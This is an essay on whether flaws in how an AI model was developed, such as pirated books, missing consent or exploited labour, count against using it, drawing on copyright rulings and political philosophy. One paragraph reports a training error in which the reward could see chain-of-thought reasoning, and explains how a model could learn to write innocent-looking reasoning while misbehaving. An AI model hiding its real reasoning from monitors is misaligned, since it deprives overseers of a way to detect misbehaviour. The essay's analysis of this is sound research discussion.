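# Process or Product: Judging Whether an AI System Was Legitimately Developed

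## The question and the background it needs

Whether a developer made an AI system legitimately is a question about the system's history: where the developer got the training data, whom it asked, how carefully it ran the training and who approved the release. That history is the *process*. The *product* is the finished model and what it does in use. Authors and newspapers have sued over the process, and safety researchers study it to help predict how a model will behave. People disagree about whether a *taint*, meaning a wrong or fault in the process, can be a reason against using a product that works well.

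### Two models that behave alike

Suppose two companies each train a language model on the same books. One downloads the books from a pirate site and produces Model P. The other pays for a licence to every title and produces Model L. The two models give the same answers and refuse the same requests on every test anyone runs. Is there any objection to deploying Model P that does not also apply to deploying Model L?

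The case has a strict version and a loose one. In the strict version, the two companies use the same text, code and random starting point, so training produces identical weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves). Model P then cannot behave differently from Model L in future, and the only difference is whether the company paid for the text. In the loose version, the companies used different editions or methods, and the models have agreed on every test so far but might differ on an input no one has tried. Anyone who cares about history only as a clue to behaviour has reason to worry about the loose version but not the strict one.

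Researchers have built near-twins of this kind, though with milder wrongs than piracy. In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) trained one model of 1.5 billion parameters on a large web corpus. They trained another on the same corpus after removing every site whose owner, as of January 2025, barred AI crawlers, the programs that collect web pages. The filter removed about 8% of the text. Averaged over ten benchmarks, the unfiltered model scored 42.5 and the filtered one 42.8. But the filtered model did worse on facts from tables and lists and on statements altered to mislead, and medical pages were hard to replace. The filtered corpus also still held some *New York Times* text, largely because other sites had republished the articles.

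A fully licensed Model L is also possible, at least at modest size. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) describes eight terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text, and two 7-billion-parameter models trained on it that perform comparably to models trained on unlicensed text with similar computing power. Because these models are small, it remains unclear whether a leading developer could do without unlicensed text.

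Sometimes a model's development history alone decides which version the public gets. Li (2026), in *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model*, trained two versions of a model that reads reports of clinical trials. The version trained on all 2,657 training articles scored 0.940 on the main accuracy measure. The version trained on only the 1,431 articles with permissive licences scored 0.925, even though it could take in more of each article at a time. Li released the weaker model and kept the stronger one private after finding that the law is unsettled on whether anyone may openly release weights trained on the restricted articles.

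### Three meanings of "legitimate"

People who call an AI system legitimate may mean that its development was lawful, morally permissible, or properly authorised by the people affected. A system can meet one of these standards and fail another, and much of the disagreement comes from confusing them.

Copyright shows how lawfulness and authorisation separate. In the United States, a developer who copies a book without permission infringes the owner's exclusive right to reproduce it, unless a defence applies. The defence that matters most is *fair use*, which allows some copying without permission. Courts weigh four factors:

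- the purpose and character of the use
- the nature of the copied work
- how much of it the copier took
- the effect on the market for the work

Atkinson and Morrison (2024), in *Unsettled Law*, argue that fair use is the only workable defence for developers at this scale, because they must copy each work into a dataset and then copy it again to train on it. They expect the defence to depend mostly on the purpose of the use and the harm to the market, and little on the nature of the work or the amount taken. Courts have since begun to rule, and in *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025) a federal judge treated training on books and keeping a library of pirated copies as separate acts.

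When a fair use defense succeeds, the copying is lawful even though the author has not agreed to it. Atkinson and Morrison think that a company can follow the letter of copyright law while ignoring its spirit, leaving people whom most of society would consider wronged with little recourse.

Releasing a model can also break the law without seeming morally wrong. Suppose a court held that releasing Li's stronger model would breach the licences on some of the articles. Anyone may read those articles for free, and the model would help people who review medical evidence, so many people would see nothing morally wrong with releasing it.

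Authorisation is the hardest of the three to define, because it depends on who counts as affected and what counts as agreeing. A publisher that owns the copyright in a novel can license it for training over the novelist's objection, so even Model L may lack the consent of some of the people who wrote the books it was trained on. Many websites rely on browsewrap, terms linked at the foot of the page that bind anyone who uses the site. If those terms let the owner sell users' posts for training, the users have formally agreed, but hardly any of them will know it. The people affected might also include the workers who label data, or the public that has to live with the system. The public could agree only through something like a government permit.

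### How developers make a language model

Development begins with developers and hired data workers collecting text, mostly from the web, and removing duplicates and harmful material. Most of the wrongs that reach court occur at this stage. Theft is the plainest. Atkinson and Morrison cite Books3, a training dataset of nearly 200,000 books reproduced without authorisation, and LibGen, a pirate site with more than 4.5 million. Lack of consent is milder and far more common. *The German Commons* (2025), which presents a collection of openly licensed German text, notes that the origin of web text is hard to establish and that asking every author for consent is infeasible at that scale. Developers can also breach licence terms, for example by training a commercial model on articles licensed only for non-commercial use.

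Website owners can use a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers what they may collect. In the system card (a developer's published account of a new model) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that its crawler follows standard industry practice on these files and stays out of password-protected pages. In its summary of the training data for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic (2026) words this a little more loosely, stating that the crawler respects the files "where appropriate". An opt-out also works only from the day the owner writes it. The corpus that Fan and colleagues filtered came from a crawl that had honoured the opt-outs in place at the time, so much of what they removed belonged to owners who objected later.

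The next stage is *pretraining*. The developer runs the text through the model, which predicts each next word or piece of a word, and an algorithm adjusts the weights after each error. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than a hundred independent experts, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. A typical fault at this stage is contamination, in which benchmark questions get into the training text and the model later scores well on material it has already seen. Contamination matters for Model P and Model L because it is a fault in the process that makes the product look better in tests.

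Pretraining produces a model with broad knowledge but unreliable behaviour. Developers then refine it in *post-training*, partly by showing it good examples and partly by *reinforcement learning*, in which they reward outputs they want and penalise others. The rewards may come from human judgements or from automatic checks, such as whether a piece of code runs. Actual training processes have more steps. For example, *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a fully open model, lists three phases of base training followed by supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning.

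Post-training depends heavily on human labour, so workers can be exploited at this stage as well as in data labelling. A worker may have signed a lawful contract and still have had no real choice about the pay or the material they had to view. Anthropic has committed to using only platforms that share its belief in fair pay and keep safe workplaces, but nobody could tell from examining the model whether it has kept that commitment.

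Training errors are a different kind of taint because they need not wrong anyone. Many recent models write out their reasoning before answering, in a *chain of thought* that developers read for signs of misbehaviour. If the reward depends on that reasoning, the model may learn to write innocent-looking reasoning and misbehave anyway. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, a site for safety researchers, discusses an error of this kind that Anthropic had disclosed. The error exposed the chain of thought to the reward system in about 8% of the training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, and it also affected two other models. The essay argues that this proves the process was inadequate and that a few hours of checking would probably have caught the error. One commenter agreed about the process but doubted that the error did any harm, because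 the affected tasks were things like office work, where the grade had no reason to depend on the model's reasoning. Another replied that a grader could easily have marked down a stated plan to cheat. Outsiders cannot settle this by observing that the finished model behaves well, since both commenters would predict that.

At *release*, the developer either offers access through its own service or publishes the weights for anyone to download. Published weights are very hard to recall, which is one reason Li's caution came before release.

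Finally, developers *reuse* models. They update old weights, start new models from them, or train a new model on an old one's outputs, which is called distillation. Reuse can quickly leave gaps in the record of how a model was made. Li, for example, started the released model from an earlier model's weights and acknowledged not having checked the licence of each text used to train that earlier model. Outsiders know much less about most advanced models, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists limited public knowledge of how developers build them as a main gap in the evidence.

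### Two distinctions from political philosophy

The American philosopher Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), sorted principles of justice by what a person must know to apply them. An *end-state* principle requires knowing only who has what at a given time, while a *historical* principle requires knowing how they came to have it. Essential Scholars (2023) gives the example that if Smith steals Brown's car and gives it to Jones, Jones is not entitled to it.

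The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* shows what a snapshot can miss. In its example, three people have incomes of 4, 22 and 13. Someone who wants the largest total will choose this distribution, because the alternatives have lower totals. The income figures are accurate but leave out the most important fact, which is that the first person is the slave of the second and the third is the overseer. A table of test scores for Model P and Model L is a snapshot in the same sense.

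The analogy has limits. Nozick's theory concerns who is entitled to hold a thing, not whether the thing is safe or useful. Jones has the very car that Brown lost, but a model is not a stack of books, and how much of the books remains in it is a factual question. Even for institutions, history may not be decisive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a hypothetical state whose founders seized power through murder and plunder, then reformed and began to respect everyone's rights, and suggests that its legitimacy should depend mainly on how it behaves now. Nozick also allowed for *rectification*, an act that makes up for an unjust taking, though he never worked out what it requires. Working out who owes what to whom is much harder two hundred years after a theft than when a stolen goat can be returned the next day.

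John Rawls, whose *A Theory of Justice* (1971) was Nozick's main target, drew a distinction among procedures. *Procedural justice* (2015), an entry in *The Cambridge Rawls Lexicon*, sets out his three cases with an example of each:

- *Perfect* procedural justice: there is a separate standard for the right result and a procedure sure to reach it, as when one person cuts a cake and the other chooses.
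- *Imperfect* procedural justice: there is a separate standard but no procedure sure to meet it, as in a criminal trial, which sometimes convicts the innocent.
- *Pure* procedural justice: there is no separate standard, and a fair procedure makes the result fair whatever it is, as in a lottery.

Much of the disagreement about AI depends on which of these its development resembles. Safety looks like the trial, because a system is safe enough or it isn't, whatever its history, but no one can observe this directly across every situation, just as a jury cannot observe guilt. How the developer trained and tested the system is then part of the reason to trust the result. Permission to use a book looks more like the lottery, where examining the winning ticket doesn't show whether the draw was rigged. Apart from the owner's agreement, there may be no fact about which company ought to have the book.

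### Four positions

If only the finished system matters, any objection to Model P applies equally to Model L. If a wrongful origin counts in itself, the piracy is a reason against deploying Model P even if it never changes an output, though other reasons may outweigh it. People who treat a model's development as evidence about its safety count a wrongful origin against it only to the extent that the origin reveals something about future behaviour that the tests could have missed. On the view that a wrong in development creates a debt, the company behind Model P may be free to deploy it, but it owes something to the authors whose books it took.

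## The view that only the finished system matters

On this view, people who do wrong in making a thing should answer for it, but their wrongdoing has no bearing on whether anyone may use the thing. Someone who holds this view can agree that the company behind Model P, the twin trained on pirated books, should pay damages or even face prosecution. But they would say that a hospital choosing between Model P and Model L should ask how well each model works, how safe it is and whom its use would harm. Since the two models behave alike, the answers will be the same for both.

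People treat many ordinary things as if only the finished product matters. If a builder cheated the workers who put up a bridge, the workers have a claim against the builder, but drivers may still cross the bridge.

On this view, harm to authors still matters if the finished system causes it. If a model's outputs draw readers away from novelists, that counts against the model equally whether or not its training data was fully licensed.

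### Three arguments for the view

The most general argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Whether people may use a thing depends only on its properties and the effects of using it.
2. A wrong done in making the thing is neither a property of it nor an effect of using it.
3. So a wrong done in making the thing is no reason against using it.

Anyone who rejects Model P because of the piracy therefore commits the *genetic fallacy*, which is judging something by its origin when the origin is irrelevant. The usual examples concern beliefs. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake biting its tail. A daydream is poor evidence, but the structure was right, and chemists who rejected it because of the daydream would have reasoned badly.

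The charge of fallacy is fair when the question is whether Model P translates accurately, but weaker when the question is whether the company is entitled to sell it. On Nozick's historical principle, Jones isn't entitled to a stolen car however well it runs, and someone who points out the theft has made no mistake in reasoning. An opponent of the view will reject the first premise, and the charge gives them no reason to accept it.

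The second argument is that withholding a beneficial system deprives users of its benefits, though most of them had no part in the wrong, and doesn't undo the wrong. The strength of this argument depends on the alternatives. If Model L is available at a similar price, the hospital loses almost nothing by giving up Model P. When Li kept back the stronger of two models for reading clinical trials, users lost only a little accuracy. The argument is much stronger where no legitimately developed substitute exists and building one would take years.

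The third argument is that learning from a work takes nothing from its owner. Bonner (2026) points out in *CHANGING THE CONVERSATION ON ART + AI* that theft requires depriving someone of something. An author whose novel goes into a training set still has the novel. The Center for Data Innovation, a policy institute, compares training to search engines, which may lawfully crawl websites without each owner's permission. But an author can lose income or control while keeping the work, so anyone making this argument needs to explain why those losses aren't like theft.

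### Shoemaker on image generators

The philosopher Shoemaker offered such an account in 2024. Shoemaker imagines a digital artist, David Davidson, who discovers that the image generator Midjourney can imitate his style in seconds because its developer trained it on his pictures. Davidson complains that he will lose commissions, that the developer is profiting from his work without paying, and that he no longer controls which pictures appear in his style. Shoemaker thinks the first complaint is serious but that none of the three shows anything like theft.

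Artists who lose commissions to AI are in a similar position to weavers who lost work to power looms. The weavers may have deserved help, but nobody had stolen from them, and artists don't have a better claim than other displaced workers merely because copyright covers their work.

The complaint about unpaid use fits the Anglo-American view that copyright exists to give people an incentive to create. Shoemaker replies that Davidson is asking for something closer to a patent. A patent lets its owner stop others from using an invention at all, so it is hard to get. Only 55.8% of US applications succeeded between 1996 and 2005. Copyright comes automatically with every original drawing, so it forbids much less, mainly copying. If it forbade every use, artists would need a licence from everyone whose work had taught or inspired them.

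The complaint about control fits a different idea of copyright, which Shoemaker traces to French law and Immanuel Kant. Kant thought that a book was its author's speech, and that publishing it without permission forced the author to speak. Training doesn't show Davidson's pictures to any audience. A new picture in his style isn't his speech unless someone passes it off as his. If imitating a style is wrong, it is wrong for human artists too.

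Shoemaker's argument depends on the factual premise that an image generator contains no copies of the pictures it was trained on. Shoemaker compares the generator to a notebook in which a visitor to the Louvre records the typical heights, materials and curves of the sculptures. If a model can reproduce its training data closely, the comparison fails to that extent. Shoemaker also assumes that developers collected the pictures from web pages that anyone may lawfully view. Model P's developer took books that other readers have to buy or borrow, so even if learning from a book takes nothing from anyone, the company still has to explain how it got the books.

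Shoemaker does see one moral difference between the machine and the human imitator. Shoemaker compares human artists to native plants, which compete with their neighbours but also help to maintain the soil, and image generators to an invasive species that could destroy the ecosystem. Shoemaker's preferred remedy is much more public funding for the arts. *ARTificial*, an essay in the *Yale Law Journal*, likewise argues that copyright is the wrong tool for these harms and warns against treating "unethical" as if it meant "illegal".

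### Lemley on tainted products

American criminal courts often exclude evidence that police found through an illegal search, along with any further evidence it led them to. Lawyers call the further evidence the "fruit of the poisonous tree". Lemley (2017), in *The Fruit of the Poisonous Tree in IP Law*, asks when intellectual property law should treat products the same way. Suppose a scientist uses a patented microscope without permission and discovers a drug. The drug doesn't infringe the microscope patent, even though the research that led to it may have.

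US law has no single rule on when wrongdoing in a product's development restricts the product itself. Trade secret law imposes the broadest liability. In *Smith v. Dravo*, a court held a company liable partly because it had used a rival's confidential patent applications to design a product that would not infringe them. Copyright law generally targets only the copying. When someone copies a work while developing a product that contains none of it, courts refuse to block or penalise sales of the product. They are much stricter if some of the work remains. A court halted the release of the film *12 Monkeys* because one scene showed a chair whose design belonged to the plaintiff.

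Lemley mostly defends copyright law's reluctance to bar products that contain nothing copied. He argues that barring such a product would give the rights holder control over value someone else created, and that society does not want to lose drugs or computer programs because of how they were made. He thinks rights holders should recover the value their own work contributed but shouldn't be able to stop the product's sale.

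Lemley doesn't hold a pure product view, though. He would let the law reach a clean product if the infringer acted deliberately and the infringement would otherwise probably go undetected or unremedied. Both conditions concern the process. Model P's developer might well meet them, since it knew the site was a pirate site and outsiders seldom see a training set. But the company also added a great deal of its own, which Lemley considers a strong reason to let it keep selling.

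### *Kadrey v. Meta*: judging copying by its effects

Fair use is a defence of an act of copying, but judges spend much of their time on what the copying produced. A clear example is the Northern District of California's *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025), in which thirteen authors, including Sarah Silverman and Junot Díaz, sued Meta for training its Llama models on their books.

Meta first tried to buy licences and discussed spending up to $100 million. It found that individual authors usually held the rights, and only one publisher quoted a price. In spring 2023, after staff took the matter to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta decided to train on books from the pirate site LibGen. It gave up on licensing after confirming that LibGen held most of the books that certain publishers could have licensed. Meta downloaded at least 666 copies of the plaintiffs' books.

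Judge Vince Chhabria gave this history little weight. He wrote that calling the downloading piracy and concluding that it can't be fair use "begs the question", because the analysis is meant to determine whether the copying was unlawful. He doubted that bad faith should matter much, since a copier's motives don't affect whether the result replaces the original. He also judged the downloading by its ultimate purpose, training, which he found "highly transformative", meaning very different from the purpose of the books. On that point he departed from *Bartz v. Anthropic*, which another judge of the same court had decided two days earlier.

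That left harm to the market for the books, which Chhabria considered the most important factor. He examined three kinds:

- **Reproduction.** People might read the books through the model instead of buying them. Meta's expert, using prompts designed to extract training text, got no more than 50 words and punctuation marks from any of the plaintiffs' books. The authors' expert did no better.
- **Lost licence fees.** Authors might lose what developers would have paid for training data. Chhabria rejected this as circular, because an owner loses the fee for the use in question in every fair use case.
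- **Dilution.** People might use the model to produce so many competing books that human authors lose sales, even if no output copies anything. Chhabria expected this argument to win many future cases.

The authors had barely made the dilution argument. They offered no evidence that Llama could write books that would compete with theirs, or that training on copyrighted books made it better at doing so. Meta's expert had found no discernible effect on the authors' sales shortly after Llama 3's release. Meta won, but the ruling binds only these thirteen authors, and Chhabria wrote that training on protected works without permission would probably be illegal in most cases.

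A test based on effects can therefore be harder on developers than a comparison of texts. Geddes (2026) writes in *The New Art Forgers* that courts have based infringement law on "substantial similarity" between copy and original since the mid-nineteenth century, and regards dilution as a threat to that foundation. Under Chhabria's approach, the developer of a model that never repeats a sentence from a romance novel could still lose because the model floods the market for romance novels.

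Chhabria also answered the argument that users would lose out. He called it "ridiculous" to suggest that rulings against developers would stop the technology, since companies that expect to earn billions or trillions of dollars will find a way to pay for the works they need. A developer that loses on fair use often has to buy a licence, and must stop only if it can't or won't pay.

### *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS*: clean outputs, same customers

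In September 2026 the Third Circuit became the first US appeals court to decide a copyright case about AI training. ROSS Intelligence, a start-up, had built a search engine that answered legal questions with passages from judges' opinions, which are not copyrighted. A contractor wrote about 25,000 memos to train it, each pairing a question with four to six passages that ranged from "great" to "irrelevant". The writers based thousands of the questions on headnotes, the short statements of legal points that Thomson Reuters's editors write for its Westlaw database. The finished search engine did not show users any headnotes.

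ROSS made a nearly pure version of the product argument. It asked the court whether fair use protects internal use of the headnotes to train an engine that "produced only non-infringing outputs", according to the *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence* case page on ChatGPT Is Eating the World. Its lawyer told the Third Circuit (2026) that the lower court's ruling "brings into question the core technology of the AI revolution".

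The judges disagreed, and Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), writing for the court in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". The court upheld a ruling that ROSS had infringed copyright in 2,243 headnotes. It held that the headnotes were original enough to protect and that ROSS had used them for "a highly similar purpose" while aiming to compete directly with Westlaw. ROSS had advertised itself against Westlaw, and some law firms had switched. Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* reports that ROSS conceded at the hearing that "at some level" a user would find the two products the same.

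Brinsa (2026), in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*, concludes that the court cared less about the training step than about what the model was for. On this reading, the court still judged the product, but by its place in the market as well as the text it displayed. ROSS's product threatened Westlaw even though its outputs did not reproduce Westlaw's copyrighted text.

The ruling's reach is uncertain. Montgomery-Reeves noted that ROSS's system was not generative, because it returned existing passages rather than creating new expression. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers nevertheless expect an early test of the reasoning in other AI cases. Writing for the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, Madigan (2026) argues in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* that the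 court's fair use reasoning should concern companies sued over generative AI. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticises the court on fair use and on merger, the doctrine that denies copyright where an idea can be put in only a few ways. When the trial judge ruled against ROSS, Sag (2025), in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*, called the technology "a decidedly niche application". A chatbot trained on Westlaw's headnotes and sold to lawyers for research would be much closer to ROSS than a general chatbot, which has many uses that don't compete with any particular book.

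Neither case goes as far as the product view. If ROSS's contractor had written every question from scratch, the engine might have worked just as well and won the same customers from Westlaw, but Thomson Reuters would have had no claim that ROSS copied its headnotes. Model L could flood the market for novels as quickly as Model P, yet the authors who licensed their books to its developer could not sue over the training. Courts consider the product when deciding whether copying without permission was fair, but whether the developer had permission depends on the process.

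### Taking first and paying later

If the law penalises only the wrongdoer and leaves the product on sale, a developer may take what it wants and treat any damages as a business expense. A rival that waits for licences falls behind. The writers who sued Meta in *Kadrey* argued that approving its conduct would encourage piracy. Judge Chhabria replied that this assumed the answer, because the case was about whether developers have to pay at all. That reply is reasonable when it is unclear whether the copying was lawful, but it doesn't help when the copying was plainly wrong.

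Defenders of this view can reply that the penalty is too low. Lemley notes that every branch of intellectual property law allows larger awards against deliberate infringers, up to three times the damages for patents, trademarks and trade secrets. These awards are meant to push them into negotiating licences. Economists also commonly recommend higher penalties for wrongs that often go undetected.

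Penalties may have to be very high to deter developers from taking books without a licence. Suppose licences would cost $100 million, a court would make a developer caught without them pay $300 million, and the chance of getting caught is one in five. The expected penalty is $60 million, so taking the books is cheaper than licensing them. The penalty would have to exceed $500 million to remove that advantage, and be higher still if skipping the negotiations gets the model to market sooner.

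Trade secret law can remedy the time advantage. In Lemley's example, Anne needs two years to bring a secret invention to market, and Benjamin steals the idea after one year. A court can keep Benjamin off the market for a year, which cancels his advantage and leaves the product intact. Likewise, a court could in principle hold back Model P for as long as licensing would have taken.

That would restrict the product because of its history, which the view seems to rule out. Its supporters could accept the delay as a penalty meant to deter future developers, while maintaining that nothing is wrong with Model P itself. But users would then bear part of the penalty, and the second argument for the view was that they shouldn't. Supporters who care about deterrence have to weigh it against the burden on users, and can no longer say that history never matters to whether a model should be on sale.

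### What nobody can observe

Judging a system by what it does also assumes that people can find out what it does. The two court cases show how difficult this can be, even when safety is not at issue. Nobody could have discovered ROSS's copying from its search results. The trial judge established it by comparing the headnotes with the training memos and the original opinions. In *Kadrey*, Chhabria admitted that his finding on market harm "may be in significant tension with reality", because he could rule only on the evidence before him.

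Safety raises the same problem with higher stakes, since a model can pass every test and still fail on an input that nobody tried. Supporters of this view can answer that developers should test more widely, release models gradually and withdraw any that cause harm. This works reasonably well for harms that are visible and reversible, but badly once a developer has published the weights and can no longer withdraw the model.

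A better reply separates what makes a system acceptable from how people find out whether it is. Someone buying a used car may care only about how it will run and still ask for the service history. Similarly, someone who holds that only behaviour matters can still want to read the training records. They could even accept a presumption against successors of a badly trained model, if tests were likely to miss an inherited fault.

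This reply saves the principle but gives up much of its practical appeal, which was that nobody would need to investigate a model's past. On safety, people who hold the view would now do much the same as people who treat a model's development as evidence. The view is still distinctive in the strict version of the two-model case, where the weights are identical and those who hold it see no objection to using Model P.

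## The view that a wrongful origin counts in itself

People who think a wrongful origin counts in itself object to Model P even if its weights are identical to Model L's, because the company wronged the authors whose books it took. The objection needn't be decisive. If Model P were the only model that could read a certain kind of medical scan, the patients' need for it might easily outweigh the authors' complaint.

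People who hold this view object to the relation between those who use a thing and those who were wronged in making it. The objection can't be to the weights themselves. Suppose the company behind Model P deleted its file and bought a licensed copy of Model L. Its customers would be running exactly the same numbers as before, but most of the objection would be gone. The company would still owe the authors something for the earlier taking. A stolen car is similar, since nothing under the bonnet changes when Jones pays Brown for it.

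Supporters give three grounds for the view. The *property* ground is that authors own their work, so a developer who takes it has no right to build with it. The *consent* ground is that developers use people's work for a purpose those people never agreed to, whoever owns the copyright. The third ground, *benefiting from injustice*, concerns everyone who gains from a wrong, including people who had no part in it. A case can fall under one ground but not another. A novelist whose publisher licensed a book to Model L's developer over the novelist's objection has a complaint about consent but not about property. A hospital that subscribes to Model P has taken nothing from anybody, so only the third ground applies to it directly.

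### Goetze on the theft of labour

In *AI Art is Theft*, the philosopher Goetze (2024) develops the property argument from artists' protests against image generators such as Midjourney and Stable Diffusion. Developers train these systems on captioned pictures from the web, and one common dataset, LAION-5B, holds nearly five billion of them.

The protesters call this theft, and Goetze considers what they could mean. An open letter described it as the "greatest art heist in history", which is literally false because no artist has lost an original picture. Plagiarism fits some cases, since generators occasionally reproduce a training picture almost exactly, and users of Stable Diffusion found that they got better fantasy scenes by typing the name of the Polish artist Greg Rutkowski. But close copies are uncommon, and novice painters also imitate artists they admire. Goetze concludes that the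 protesters' main charge is theft of labour. One digital artist compared developers to people who send robots to harvest a farmer's wheat and deliver it to bakers. The farmer is not paid, even if the bread is excellent.

Goetze turns this comparison into an argument with the help of John Locke, the seventeenth-century English philosopher who traced property back to work:

1. People own themselves, and so they own their labour.
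2. When people work on materials they are free to use, they mix their labour with those materials and so own the result.
3. Artists work on materials that everyone is free to use, such as ideas, stories, techniques and pictures in the public domain.
4. So artists own their pictures.
5. Someone who makes a new thing from another person's property without permission has no right to it, however much work they add. A baker who makes a cake from stolen grain has no right to claim the cake.
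6. So developers have no right to build models from artists' pictures without permission.

Goetze means this as a moral argument, and acknowledges that the US Supreme Court has rejected the idea that effort alone earns copyright. Philosophers have attacked the second step most. Nozick asked why someone who mixes labour with a thing should gain the thing rather than just lose the labour. Someone who pours a can of tomato juice into the sea doesn't come to own the sea. Goetze sets this problem aside and assumes that a workable account of mixing is possible.

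The fifth step is too strong. *Wetherbee v. Green*, decided by Michigan's Supreme Court in 1871, concerned a man who cut down someone else's trees, apparently believing he had permission, and made them into barrel hoops. The timber was worth $25 and the hoops nearly $700. The court said that if he had acted in good faith, he could keep the hoops and pay for the timber, because his work had raised its value so much. Courts treat people who knew they were stealing far more harshly. The company behind Model P knew it was using a pirate site, so it resembles Goetze's baker. A developer that collected public web pages in the honest belief that this was lawful is closer to the hoop maker.

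Sceptics also object that each author contributes almost nothing to a model. Techdirt's *Copyright Licensing For AI Training Won’t Make Anything “Fair”* argues that licensing would bring each creator a very small payment. If a developer paid $1 billion for 100 million works, each would earn $10. But a low price doesn't entitle anyone to take a work without permission. A bank clerk who moves one cent out of each of ten million accounts has stolen $100,000, though no customer would notice. A small contribution does limit what an author can demand. A novelist has a good claim to be asked and paid for one novel but a poor claim to veto a model built from 100 million works. So the property ground supports complaints against the developer much better than it supports a ban on the model.

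*The AI Copyright Trap* (2025) warns against the "if value, then (property) right" fallacy and rejects the idea that copying without permission is wrong in itself. Goetze's argument avoids the fallacy because it starts from the artist's work and not from the developer's profit, but it is more vulnerable to the objection about copying. A farmer whose grain is stolen no longer has it, while an artist whose picture is copied still has the picture, so it is unclear what exactly is wrong with taking the copy.

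Goetze responds by redefining theft as using something without the consent of the person who has a claim to it. Theft in this sense is wrong because it disrespects that person. This would answer Bonner's point that theft requires depriving someone of something. But it also means the property argument can't succeed unless the consent argument does.

### Consent, and why human learners don't need to ask

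Every painter has learned from other people's pictures, mostly without asking. If developers need permission to train AI on pictures, then art students seem to need permission to learn from them too, which would make nearly all art theft.

Goetze replies that developers need explicit permission unless a shared understanding takes its place. Artists who post their pictures know that other people will study and imitate them, and they generally consider this a good thing. No such understanding covered the mass collection of pictures for training, because until recently most artists didn't know about it. Goetze compares this to Facebook, where people who share personal details to keep in touch with friends haven't thereby agreed to let the company use those details to target advertisements.

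This makes the wrong depend partly on what people expected when they published, but it needn't fade as expectations change, because people can expect something without agreeing to it. An illustrator who posts a drawing today knows that crawlers will probably collect it but hasn't agreed to that, just as people who leave bicycles outside in a city full of thieves haven't agreed to lose them. Many authors have also refused explicitly. *Don't train your model on my novel* describes statements on the copyright pages of novels that forbid anyone to train AI on the text. A sizeable minority of recent books carry one, both self-published and traditionally published. The statements probably have no legal force, but a developer who has seen one can hardly claim that the author was willing to share the text.

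Payment alone would not settle a complaint about consent. Creators regard consent and control as prerequisites for compensation, according to *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (2026). Someone who borrows a neighbour's car without asking and leaves money for the petrol has still denied the neighbour the chance to refuse.

The opposing principle is a freedom to learn. In *Preserving the Freedom to Learn in AI*, Perault (2026) holds that people who can legally access information should be free to read it, analyse it and build on it, and that restricting AI would threaten this freedom. Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm that published the paper, invests in AI companies and so has an interest in the answer. Even if we accept the principle, it covers only legal access, which Model P's developer didn't have.

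Kang (2026), in *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation*, explains that Authors Alliance opposes the market dilution theory because authors also build on existing works, and a legal rule written with AI in mind will not stay confined to AI. A rule requiring consent could also reach beyond AI. That is a good reason to draft it narrowly, but it doesn't show that developers treated anyone well.

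Goetze also distinguishes developers from students by scale. A student draws on a limited number of pictures and works slowly, while a generator draws on millions or billions and produces images very fast. Locke allowed people to take from the common stock only if they left "enough, and as good" for others. Learning from pictures doesn't use them up, but there are only so many commissions, and Goetze thinks that generators take work from people who were already badly off and pass the gains to large technology companies. This argument is about the effects of generators rather than their origins. It counts equally against Model L, and Goetze accepts that paying royalties would leave the injustice in place.

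### McIntyre's right to restrict training

The philosopher James McIntyre looks for a right that creators could hold against developers but not against students. He offers two arguments in *The Right to Restrict AI Training* (2026). Bozenhard summarises and criticises both in *Inspirational Responsibility, Intellectual Property, and AI Training* (2026).

McIntyre's patent-like argument begins by granting creators the broad right that Shoemaker thought they were wrong to demand. This right would restrict human learners as well as developers, except that people's right to freedom of thought usually outweighs it. An AI model has no moral status and so no freedom of thought to weigh against the creator's right, which therefore still applies to training. McIntyre ends up doubting the argument's starting premise, that authorship gives anyone so broad a right.

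A critic could also say that McIntyre is considering the wrong party's freedom, since people build and use models. Copying a million books onto a server doesn't look much like thinking. A historian who trains a small model on Victorian novels to study how their language changed is a harder case, because the training is part of the historian's inquiry.

McIntyre prefers an argument from art galleries. A gallery may let visitors look at its paintings but forbid them to take photographs. The rule restricts a copying technology but not learning, since a student can still study the paintings. In the same way, McIntyre argues, the owner of a website may admit human readers and block crawlers that collect training data. This argument doesn't require anyone to claim ownership of a style or an idea. It needs some modification to fit Model P, because the pirate site let anyone download its books. A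 thief who hangs stolen paintings in a gallery can't give visitors permission to photograph them, so the permission has to come from the original owner.

Bozenhard objects that McIntyre set out to protect creators but ended up protecting website owners. McIntyre expects creators to negotiate with these owners. Bozenhard thinks a few famous artists could, but most depend on galleries and platforms for their audience and have to accept the terms they get. The platform may even be the company that wants to train an AI model on their work. Meta trains on public Instagram and Facebook posts going back to 2007, and in many countries users have no practical way to opt out. An illustrator who leaves Instagram in protest may lose most of the people who see their work.

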